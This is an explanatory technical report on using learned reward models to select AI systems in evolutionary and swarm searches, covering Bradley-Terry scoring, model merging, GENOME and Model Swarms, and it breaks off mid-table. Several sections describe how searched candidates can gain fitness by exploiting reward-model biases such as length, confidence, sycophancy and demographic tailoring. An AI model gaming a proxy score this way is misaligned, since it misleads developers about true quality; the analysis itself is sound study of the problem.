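# Learned preference models as selection criteria in population-based search over AI systems

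## What reward models and population-based search are

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response, usually text written by an AI system. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same request. Some authors call it a preference model. Population-based search is a much older idea, and evolutionary algorithms are its best-known form. It scores a group of candidate solutions, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by altering or combining those.

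Population-based search can easily use a reward model to select among AI systems. The reward model scores the text each system writes, and the search uses those scores to determine which systems stay in the population. People might be involved only at the start, when they supply the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it hard to rate answers on a fine scale. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, remarked that nobody can tell a 62 from a 63 on a hundred-level scale, and that raters get tired from having to try. He favoured scales of five or seven levels. The data for a reward model usually comes from an even coarser judgment, in which raters only choose the better of two responses.

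The raw material is then a long list of choices: for this prompt, response A over response B. To get from choices to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that A beats B depend only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

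The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any score difference into a probability. Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.7 and B at 0.7. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' actual choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if an annotator picks A and 1.31 if an annotator picks B. The correction to the gap is also larger when an annotator picks B, which narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73, than when an annotator picks A, which widens it with a strength of 0.27. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the corrections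 cancel and the gap stays at 1.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 1.7 has no meaning on its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that responses from the initial model averaged zero. Their reward models were GPT-3-style language models with an added output that gives a single number. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data improved all of them.

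A reward model's score is a proxy for true quality, meaning whatever the annotators and eventual users actually want, and the two can differ. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, holds that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. To measure the gap, researchers would have to collect new human judgements repeatedly, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. This "gold" model chose between pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They could then compute both the proxy score and the "true" score for any response, although the gold model is itself only a stand-in for people.

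### The usual ways of using the score

Developers normally use a reward model with a single language model, in one of two ways. One is policy-gradient training, which changes the language model's weights. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training then uses backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affected the output, to adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. PPO and GRPO are common algorithms of this kind.

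Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far such training has moved a model from its starting point. They sample many responses from the new model, take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the new model gives every response it writes exactly twice the old probability, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Many developers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to penalize the model for moving away from the original model.

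The other route, best-of-n, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for 4 responses and about 5.9 nats for 1,000. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 responses per prompt, which is still only about 10 nats.

Best-of-n is already a form of selection, with responses as the candidates. It lacks inheritance because it stops after one round and generates no new responses from the winner.

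### Scoring, selecting and varying

The candidates in an evolutionary search can be anything that a program can copy and alter. In a search over AI systems, a candidate can be a full set of model weights, a model merged from several others, the text of a prompt, or a program that calls a model.

It can also be an adapter, such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which is a small trainable addition to fixed weights. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix, and training changes only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter needs two matrices with 4,096 by 8 entries each, or 65,536 in all. Developers can scale the addition up or down, or remove it, without changing the underlying model.

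In a small invented example, a developer has one language model and two adapters for it, one trained for brevity and one for a friendly tone, and wants to know how strongly to apply each. A candidate is a pair of strengths. Its fitness, the number the search uses to select candidates, is here the average proxy score of the responses the model writes to a fixed set of prompts with those strengths applied. The search begins with five random pairs and keeps two candidates in each generation.

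| Generation | Candidate | Origin | Strengths | Fitness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | random | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4 | dropped |
| 1 | B | random | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.1 | kept |
| 1 | C | random | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9 | kept |
| 1 | D | random | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.2 | dropped |
| 1 | E | random | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.3 | dropped |
| 2 | B | survivor | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.1 | kept |
| 2 | C | survivor | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9 | dropped |
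| 2 | F | mutation of B | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.4 | kept |
| 2 | G | mutation of C | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6 | dropped |
| 2 | H | crossover of B and C | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.0 | dropped |

B and C score highest in the first generation and survive. Three children replace the others. F and G are mutations, each a copy of one parent with small random changes. H is a crossover, which takes its first strength from B and its second from C. The search scores the children, and F scores higher than both B and C. F and B become the parents of a third generation, and the loop continues until the developer runs out of money or the scores stop rising.

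Selection intensity measures how hard a round of selection was, as the number of standard deviations by which the survivors' mean fitness exceeds the population's. The first population has a mean fitness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.46. Its two survivors, B and C, average 1.0, so the selection intensity is about 1.1. In the second generation, the population mean rises to 1.0 and the standard deviation falls to 0.26, because every candidate is B, C or one of their children.

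Search designs vary. Some draw a few candidates at random and keep the best one, while an evolution strategy scores random perturbations of one parameter vector and moves the vector towards those that scored well. All of these methods need one score per candidate and no gradient, so they can search over prompts and programs as readily as weights. But the score doesn't show why a candidate did well, so the search cannot distinguish a better candidate from one that the reward model scores too high.

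### From human breeders to learned raters

For most of its early history, this kind of search relied on a person to make the selections that a reward model makes now. Takagi traces the practice to 1986, when the biologist Richard Dawkins bred insect-like figures on a computer. He picked the shapes he liked, and the program mutated the genes that set the number and angle of their branches. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) extended the method to images, textures and animations, again with a user choosing which ones would breed. The method became known as interactive evolutionary computation, which Takagi defines as evolutionary computation with a human user in place of the fitness function.

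Interactive evolutionary computation suited problems where nobody could write down what "good" meant. Takagi's survey of about 250 papers includes fitting hearing aids, where only the wearer can hear the result, and evolving a coffee blend until three professional tasters could not distinguish it from the target.

The weak point of these systems was that the human rater got tired. An evolutionary algorithm can run for thousands of generations, but Takagi put the practical limit with a human rater at 10 or 20. Music was harder to rate than pictures, because a user can take in twenty images on one screen but has to hear tunes one after another and remember them. Romero and Santos (2014), in *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists*, blame this fatigue on the inability of most such systems to judge their own output. The programs could produce any number of works but could not weed out even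 the obviously bad ones.

A natural remedy was to train a network on the user's past choices and have it select images in the user's place. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried this on pictures of the kind Sims had bred. They trained the networks on raw pixels from interactive sessions, using the images the user selected as positive examples. They tested five network architectures, hoping to evolve images like those a user would have reached by hand, and reported both successes and shortcomings.

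*GP-Music* (Johanson and Poli, 1998) is the clearest early comparison of a human rater with a learned one. It evolved short tunes, each represented as a small program of operations on notes. When a person rated the tunes, 10 generations of 20 tunes were enough to produce pleasant results. Johanson and Poli then trained a neural network on one user's ratings and ran the search without the user, for up to 50 generations of 500 tunes. The best tunes from these larger runs were pleasant, but generally not as nice as those evolved with a person rating them.

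According to Arnold's seminar talk on the system, *GP-Music*, Johanson and Poli collected 200 new ratings, trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 7.16 points on a scale of 1 to 100, which they considered a success. Yet the automatic runs gave mixed results, and longer runs were not consistently better. One possible reason is that the search favors tunes with high scores, so it may keep tunes the network overrates even if the network's average error is low. The experiment cannot prove that this was the cause. The network may have been too crude to guide the search after training on only 100 ratings, and Arnold considers the results statistically insignificant.

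Other researchers used learned raters to evolve controllers for machines, which is closer to the subject of this report. Takagi describes an obstacle-avoiding robot whose controller was evolved first using a person's evaluations and then using a model of those evaluations. In another project, researchers evolved an engine controller using a neural network that had learned a driver's preferences. Fitness prediction of any kind accounts for only 16 of the roughly 250 entries in Takagi's tally of the field. He doubted that anyone could model a personal preference perfectly, and he saw keeping the person in the loop as the strength of the interactive method.

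His survey also notes that human raters tire and that their judgements of the same image or sound drift from one moment to the next, but simulations with measured human fluctuations showed little effect on the search. A learned rater, by contrast, does not tire and is consistent, so if it overrates a certain kind of candidate, it will do so in every generation, and that candidate's descendants will benefit too.

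Reward models are now trained on far more data than GP-Music's rater was. Gao and colleagues used up to 90,000 comparisons, while Johanson and Poli had 100 ratings. The candidates have also changed, from tunes to whole AI systems. It is still unsettled how true quality is affected when a learned approximation of preference is used to select which of those systems survive.

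## How preference scores become a fitness value for a whole system

A reward model scores one response to one prompt, but selection requires one number per candidate. To produce that number, the developer chooses a set of prompts, each candidate answers them, and the reward model scores every answer. The search then combines each candidate's scores into a single value and, in many designs, rescales or ranks those values across the population.

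In *Model Swarms*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched in this way over LoRA adapters for Gemma-7B, a Google language model. They began with ten adapters, each trained on different data, and blended random pairs to fill a population of 20. A candidate's fitness was its reward-model score on 200 instructions from the public AlpacaFarm collection. In each round, the algorithm moved every candidate's weights, partly towards the best candidate found so far, and scored the result on the same instructions. A search that ran to the 50-round limit would need about 200,000 responses, each scored by the reward model.

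### Why every candidate needs the same prompts

The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, and annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Raising all the scores for one prompt by 5 and lowering all those for another by 3 therefore changes no prediction. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) shows more generally that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the Bradley-Terry model unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores, so a score of 2 on a recipe request need not mean the same as a score of 2 on a tax question.

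Suppose the constant happens to be 3 for recipes and −1 for tax. If candidate A answers only recipe requests and candidate B only tax questions, A will look 4 points better than an equally good B. If both answer the same N prompts, the difference between their mean scores is

mean(A) − mean(B) = (1/N) Σ [(a_i + c_i) − (b_i + c_i)] = (1/N) Σ (a_i − b_i)

where a_i and b_i are the two candidates' scores on prompt i without the constant, and c_i is the constant. It drops out of every term. *Poolwise* (2026) includes a direct check of this for several reward models. Subtracting eighteen different sets of per-prompt offsets from the scores on 378 prompts never changed the order of the responses to any one prompt.

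Real reward models have such offsets. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the same response under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Scores were systematically higher under the white and male versions of the prompt. A shared prompt set removes this constant preference, but not a second effect in the same data, a bonus for responses tailored to the version of the prompt being scored. Candidates can therefore gain fitness by tailoring their answers to a user's demographic group.

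The constants cancel in differences between means, but a candidate's median or lowest raw score still depends on them, so a developer who wants to use one of those should first subtract the score of a fixed reference response to each prompt. Alternatively, the developer could collect comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require annotators to compare responses to the same prompt.

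Scores from two reward models also differ in their units, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns against comparing score margins across models for this reason. A plain average of the two models' scores gives more weight to the model with the wider spread, unless the developer first puts the scores on a common scale.

### Mean, win rate, worst case and ratings

The mean is the simplest way to combine scores, but it can give a very different result from other methods. For example, a new candidate that scores 5 points higher than its parent on 10% of prompts and 0.2 points lower on the other 90% has a mean score 0.32 points higher, even though it scores lower on most prompts.

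| Rule | Calculation | New candidate | Parent | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score difference | 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.2 | +0.32 | 0 | new candidate |
| Win rate | share of prompts with the higher score | 10% | 90% | parent |
| Mean predicted preference | 0.1 × 99.3% + 0.9 × 45.0% | 50.4% | 49.6% | new candidate, barely |
| Mean log of predicted preference over the parent | 0.1 × (−0.007) + 0.9 × (−0.798) | −0.719 | −0.693 | parent |

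The third rule averages the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator would prefer the new candidate's response. A score gap of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%. Doubling the gap to 10 adds less than one percentage point to that probability but doubles the gap's contribution to the mean score. The fourth rule takes the logarithm of the same probability, with the parent's response as the reference. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives this transformation for the goal of producing responses that beat a reference. An improvement on a single prompt can add at most 0.69, but losses are unbounded.

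Which candidate should be kept depends on what the 5-point gains are. If the parent gave dangerous medical advice on those prompts and the new candidate fixed it, the fix is worth a small loss of polish elsewhere, but selecting by win rate would discard it. If the new candidate instead uses a phrase that the reward model badly overrates, the mean would count the whole error in its favor.

Most candidates soon beat a weak reference on nearly every prompt, so their win rates against it no longer separate them. Win rates between candidates can also form a cycle. For example, if three candidates rank A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts. A tournament between them has no winner, even though the scores on each prompt are consistent.

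Elo ratings, which come from chess, use a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry formula to turn a record of wins and losses into one number per player. They suit judges that can only compare two responses at a time, and REvolve, a system that evolves reward functions, uses them as fitness. Ratings depend on the opponents, so a search that replaces its population needs to keep some old candidates in the tournament to make ratings comparable across generations. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that Elo loses information about particular pairs because it merges a system's record against closely related systems with its record against everything else. Evolutionary searches mostly choose between closely related systems, so comparing them directly on shared prompts is usually more informative than comparing their Elo ratings.

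A worst-case rule uses a candidate's lowest score as its fitness, either over prompts or over categories of prompt. High scores elsewhere then can't make up for poor results on one kind of request, but fitness depends on little data. If 200 prompts fall into ten equal categories, each category mean is based on 20 prompts. Feng and colleagues used a softer version, the harmonic mean of the two results, when they optimised for two tasks at once. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.45, so a candidate with 0.6 on both would score higher. The harmonic mean only makes sense for positive numbers, and raw reward-model scores are often negative.

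### How many prompts a search needs

A different set of prompts would have given a different fitness. The typical size of this sampling error is the standard error, which equals the standard deviation of the scores across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 1/√200, or about 0.07.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the difference between two systems' scores on each prompt and taking the standard error of these paired differences. Some prompts produce high scores for every candidate and others produce low ones, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. If both candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 1. Resolving a gap of 0.1 at two standard errors requires a standard error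 of 0.05, which takes 400 prompts with pairing and 800 without.

Even with 400 prompts, a true gap of 0.1 would produce a measured gap larger than two standard errors only about half the time. Miller's sample-size formula gives about 785 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A search can make progress with fewer, since it doesn't have to get every selection right, but it will often discard the better of two similar candidates. The highest of 20 noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck, so the winner's fitness tends to overstate its quality.

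These figures assume independent prompts. DROP, a reading-comprehension test that Miller uses as an example, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. A developer who writes 20 prompts and paraphrases each ten times has far fewer than 200 independent prompts.

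The mix of prompts matters as much as the number, because it sets the weight of each kind of request. If 2% of the prompts concern medication, a candidate can get much worse at those and still have a higher mean score. Sampling prompts from real user requests weights each task by how often users ask for it. A developer who cares more about rare, serious failures has to include more prompts that test for them, or score those prompts separately.

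### Greedy and sampled responses

A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so the same candidate can get a different fitness each time it is evaluated. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Wang separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, he found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired test could reliably detect between typical models was 11 percentage points. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

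Sampling more answers to the same prompt soon brings diminishing returns. In a worked example by Miller, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the noise from the choice of prompts remains. His formula also implies that, for a fixed number of responses, new prompts reduce the variance more than repeated answers do, so resampling makes sense when good prompts are scarce.

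Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it avoids prediction noise. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to score randomly perturbed copies of a language model, so every difference in reward came from the perturbed weights. Feng and colleagues also used it.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. In another example, greedy decoding raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Fitness computed with greedy decoding therefore measures greedy behaviour, and the candidate that scores best may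 not be the best when users receive sampled responses.

### Z-scores, ranks and reused prompts

Rescaling scores without changing their order makes no difference to a search that only keeps the top few candidates, but it matters in an evolution strategy, where every candidate's score determines how strongly it influences the next set of weights. Qiu and colleagues converted rewards to z-scores, subtracting the generation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which keeps the scale constant as the search proceeds. To keep the algorithm simple, they left out the rank transformation that some earlier evolution strategies used.

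Z-scores and ranks respond differently when one score is far too high. In the first generation of the two-adapter example, the five fitness values were 0.4, 1.1, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.3. Their z-scores run from −1.5 for D to 1.3 for B. If the reward model had mistakenly given B an 11, B's z-score would be 2.0, and the gap between C and D would shrink from 2.4 to 0.3. The search would then barely distinguish the other four candidates. The ranks would stay the same. But ranks treat a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 3, so they amplify noise when all the candidates are nearly equal.

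The designer of a search must also choose whether to reuse the same prompts in every generation. A fixed set makes scores comparable across generations, but it repeats the same sampling error each time, and descendants can adapt to the peculiarities of those prompts. Using new prompts each generation avoids both problems but introduces new per-prompt constants, so the search must rescore survivors alongside their children. Rescoring also helps when responses are sampled, because otherwise a candidate could survive for many generations on one lucky score.

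Feng and colleagues ran between 200 and 1,000 searches with different settings, all using the same 200 instructions, and reported the candidate that did best on them. They then scored it on 550 other instructions. With the general reward model, its lead over the best starting adapter was 0.087 on the search instructions and 0.059 on the new ones, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. With a score that favoured long responses, the lead barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.128, and with one that favoured short responses it grew from 0.118 to 0.149. Overfitting to the search instructions seems to have been modest, although the results have no error bars. The test could not reveal errors in the reward model, because the same scoring method produced both sets of results.

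### Whether the reward model can judge the responses

More prompts reduce random error but don't correct a reward model that consistently overrates one kind of candidate. *CHARM* (2025) offers the most direct evidence of this bias because it compares whole systems. It checks each language model's average reward-model score against its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous responses. The two correlated strongly for every reward model tested, but some language models scored much higher than their Elo ratings warranted, which the paper calls model preference bias.

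Length is one of the best-known sources of bias. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that longer responses tend to score higher because they are more likely to contain something the annotator wanted. Its suggested remedies include a length penalty during reward-model training. The textbook also criticises the Bradley-Terry model for compressing every quality into one number, so that a safe but unhelpful response can get the same score as a helpful but less safe one.

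Style affects scores as well. *BiasReducer* (2026) treats length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) as biases. Its method adjusts only the reward model's final layer, which turns an internal representation of the response into a score. A search can easily find stylistic traits like these because they appear in all of a candidate's responses. An adapter that makes every answer a little longer and more confident could score higher on almost every prompt without being more useful on any of them.

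Multi-turn and agentic behaviour is harder still to score. A reward model trained on single replies has learned little about whether an assistant remembers a correction ten messages later. If an AI agent runs commands, edits files and then writes a summary, a reward model given only the summary cannot check whether the work succeeded. A program that tests the final state of the files provides better evidence. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists separate benchmarks for web agents and for systems that retrieve documents, and none of its own six domains covers long agent runs.

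Candidates can also produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A badly merged model might repeat itself or mix languages, and the reward model has not been trained to penalize these faults. Such text becomes more likely with each generation of the search, as candidates move away from the models whose responses the annotators compared.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

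Malik and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best reward model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Most other leading models scored below 55% on those instructions. A search for candidates that follow strict formats would do better to check the format with a short program.

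One domain uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one and keep the differences among the correct ones small. An arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" gives some candidates a fitness advantage unrelated to quality.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it works in use. They had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and had 113 reward models pick the best. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average performance on the tests. The correlation was much weaker when 17 reward models were used for PPO training. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models, and some high scorers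 did badly because they derived from a different base model than the language model being trained or had learned from different prompts.

Accuracy was a weaker guide in work from 2026. *R-Align* (2026) covers generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of language models trained on their judgements. A stricter measure that also checked the reasoning reached a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and 0.37 with their ranking in PPO, and the two older benchmarks it was compared with did worse. The 0.87 may partly reflect the wide range of quality among the 113 reward models, since it is easier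 to separate poor models from good ones than to rank several good ones.

A reward model with high accuracy can also have serious weaknesses elsewhere. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had the second-highest score on the original RewardBench, 94.0, but reached only about 65% on two tests of moral judgement. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did far better on those tests.

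Even best-of-n, the closest of these uses to population search, compares responses to a single prompt, while a search compares whole systems that may share a parent and differ in average score by a fraction of a point. *RewardBench 2* tests an easier distinction, since its wrong answers contain clear errors and its responses come from 20 different models. A reward model can score well on it and still fail to identify the better of two sibling candidates.

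## Choosing among trained models and recombining them

The simplest search over AI systems selects once from existing models and creates no new ones. A developer scores several trained models' responses to the same prompts and keeps the model with the highest average score. The models are often checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in one training run. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole systems instead of responses.

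Feng and colleagues used this method as a baseline, scoring their ten Gemma adapters with a general-purpose reward model, InternLM2-7B-reward. The highest-scoring adapter averaged 0.559 on the 200 selection instructions and 0.562 on 550 new ones, so luck had hardly inflated its selection score. With the score that favoured short responses, the winner dropped from 0.533 on the selection instructions to 0.490 on the new ones.

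They also averaged the weights of all ten adapters without using any scores. The averaged model reached 0.612 on the new instructions, well above the best single adapter. On the score that favoured long responses, it reached only 0.572, while the best single adapter reached 0.642, perhaps because averaging weakened the wordiest adapter's tendency to write long responses.

### Selection during training

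In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) selected among models during training. They trained between 10 and 80 networks in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that gradient training does not adjust). In the main version, the algorithm periodically ranks the networks and overwrites a network in the bottom 20% with the weights and hyperparameters of a random one from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8 and resumes training.

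The selection criterion can differ from the quantity that gradient training improves. In a toy example from the paper, the goal is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), but the gradient steps can only use a substitute, 1.2 − (ax² + by²), where a and b are hyperparameters. Starting from (0.9, 0.9), training with a = 1 and b = 0 brings x to zero but never changes y, so it stops at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. Training with a = 0 and b = 1 changes only y and stops at the same value. If the weaker of these two runs copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly alters its hyperparameters, the pair reaches the true maximum of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

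With 40 networks learning to act in 3D game levels, the method reached an average of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search of the same size. Populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic results, and 20 to 40 were enough for steady gains. One variant made some allowance for noise by comparing a network's last ten results with those of another network chosen at random, and copying the other network only if a statistical test showed it was better.

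Jaderberg and colleagues counted the rapid spread of lucky networks as an advantage, because a network that finds a good game strategy by chance keeps the skill in its weights. Luck is less useful in a reward-model evaluation, because a candidate that happens to sample a few high-scoring responses learns nothing from them.

Their experiment with image generators came closest to using a learned rater. They selected generators by the Inception score, which is computed from an image classifier's outputs. To avoid overfitting the generators to the score they reported, they computed the selection score with a small classifier and the reported score with a different one. The selection score rose from 6.39 to 6.80, and the reported score from 6.45 to 6.89. A developer with two reward models could run the same check, although it would miss any errors the two models share.

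For a language model, the inner loop could be PPO, and the selection criterion could be the average proxy score on separate prompts. Both loops would then optimize the same proxy, so each round of copying would spread whatever behavior the reward model overrates.

### Evolving a merge

Merging makes a new model from the weights of existing ones, without further training. The source models normally need the same architecture and a common ancestor. The simplest merge of two models is λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are their weights and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A more flexible method, task arithmetic, first subtracts the ancestor's weights from each model's weights to get a task vector τ, and then adds a chosen amount of each vector to the ancestor:

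θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

If a weight is 1.0 in the ancestor, 1.4 in model A and 0.8 in model B, its entries in the two task vectors are +0.4 and −0.2. Adding both in full gives 1.2, so the changes partly cancel. The TIES method reduces this interference by discarding small changes, choosing the dominant sign for each weight and averaging only the changes with that sign, which gives 1.4 here. Another method, DARE, sets a randomly chosen fraction p of the changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected change the same.

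These methods require several numbers, which developers usually choose by intuition. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, searched for them instead. Their three source models, one Japanese model and two English maths models, each had 7 billion parameters and descended from Mistral-7B. A candidate was a recipe with two numbers per source model, one for how strongly to apply its changes and one for how many of them to keep. The search tried 1,000 recipes using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the distribution from which it draws new candidates.

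Fitness was the share of 1,069 translated maths problems that the merged model answered with the right number and with its reasoning in Japanese, so no reward model was involved. On 250 separate problems, the best merge scored 52.0%, against 30.0% for the best source model. Combining TIES and DARE with standard settings gave 35.2%, so most of the gain came from searching for a recipe. Fine-tuning the source models on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2% at best. The strengths in the winning recipe added up to nearly 2, which is outside the range of an ordinary weighted average, where the weights add up to 1.

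Akiba and colleagues also evolved the order in which text passes through layers taken from two different models. This method alone scored 36.4%, and applying it to the merged model raised the score from 52.0% to 55.2%. However, general ability in Japanese declined, with the average over nine tasks falling from 70.5 to 66.2. The fitness function contained only maths problems, so the search did not penalize losses in other abilities.

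Every new recipe must be evaluated, and *αTransfer* (2026) notes that each evaluation takes more compute on a larger model. It explores whether coefficients found by searching on a smaller model can be used for the large one. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests reducing the number of evaluations with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. According to the survey, this produces merges of competitive quality with far fewer evaluations, particularly when only the mixing coefficients are unknown.

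### GENOME

In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied a conventional genetic algorithm to the weights of LoRA adapters. Their system, GENOME, starts with ten adapters for Gemma-2-2B and fills the population with blends of random pairs. Crossover averages two parents' weights in proportion to their fitness. Mutation picks about 30% of the candidates and adds small random numbers to about 20% of the weights in each. The fittest candidates survive automatically, and weighted random sampling fills the other places.

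GENOME's fitness was also a benchmark result, usually accuracy on 200 validation examples. Raw reward-model scores would not suit its lottery, in which a candidate's chance of selection is its fitness divided by the population's total. A reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which would affect these chances. In a population of two, candidates with scores of 1 and 2 would have chances of 33% and 67%, but adding 5 to both scores would change the chances to 46% and 54%. Negative scores could also produce negative probabilities. A developer could avoid both problems by basing the lottery on ranks.

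Selection contributed more to performance than crossover or mutation. When Zhang and colleagues chose survivors at random in an extended version, GENOME+, performance on three tasks fell by an average of 14.68%. It fell by 3.65% when they removed crossover and by 4.72% when they removed mutation.

GENOME+ beat Model Swarms by an average of 10.75% over 12 datasets. Part of that lead comes from combining the answers of the three best candidates, whereas Model Swarms returns a single model. Plain GENOME, which also returns a single model, beat Model Swarms by about 3.6% on average in the same results. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) ran both methods with two adapters each on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and they nearly tied. In five runs, GENOME's accuracy ranged from 0.547 to 0.559 and that of Model Swarms from 0.546 to 0.553.

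### Model Swarms step by step

Model Swarms adapts particle swarm optimisation, a search method from the 1990s that moves candidates through the search space without breeding them. Each adapter is a particle, its location is its weights, and its velocity is the direction and size of its current movement. The algorithm records the best location each particle has visited (its personal best) and the best and worst locations any particle has visited.

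Each of the 20 particles starts with a velocity that points at another particle chosen at random. If every particle headed straight for the current best, they would soon collapse into one spot. In each round, the algorithm calculates a new velocity for every particle:

v ← (1/C) [r_v φ_v v + r_p φ_p (p − x) + r_g φ_g (g − x) − r_w φ_w (w − x)]

Here x is the particle's location, p its personal best, g the global best and w the global worst. The first term keeps some of the old velocity, the second pulls the particle towards its personal best, the third pulls it towards the global best, and the fourth pushes it away from the global worst. The four φ values are fixed settings, while the r values are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the algorithm redraws for every update. C is the sum of the four products rφ. The particle then moves to x + λv, where λ is the step length.

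The earlier example with two adapter strengths can illustrate one update. Suppose candidate C has moved from (0.5, 0.5), still its personal best, to (0.4, 0.6), and its velocity is (−0.2, 0.2). The global best is candidate B's location, (0.9, 0.1), and the global worst is D's, (0.1, 0.3). The settings φ are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and λ is 0.5. If the four random numbers are equal, they cancel.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
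|---|---|---|
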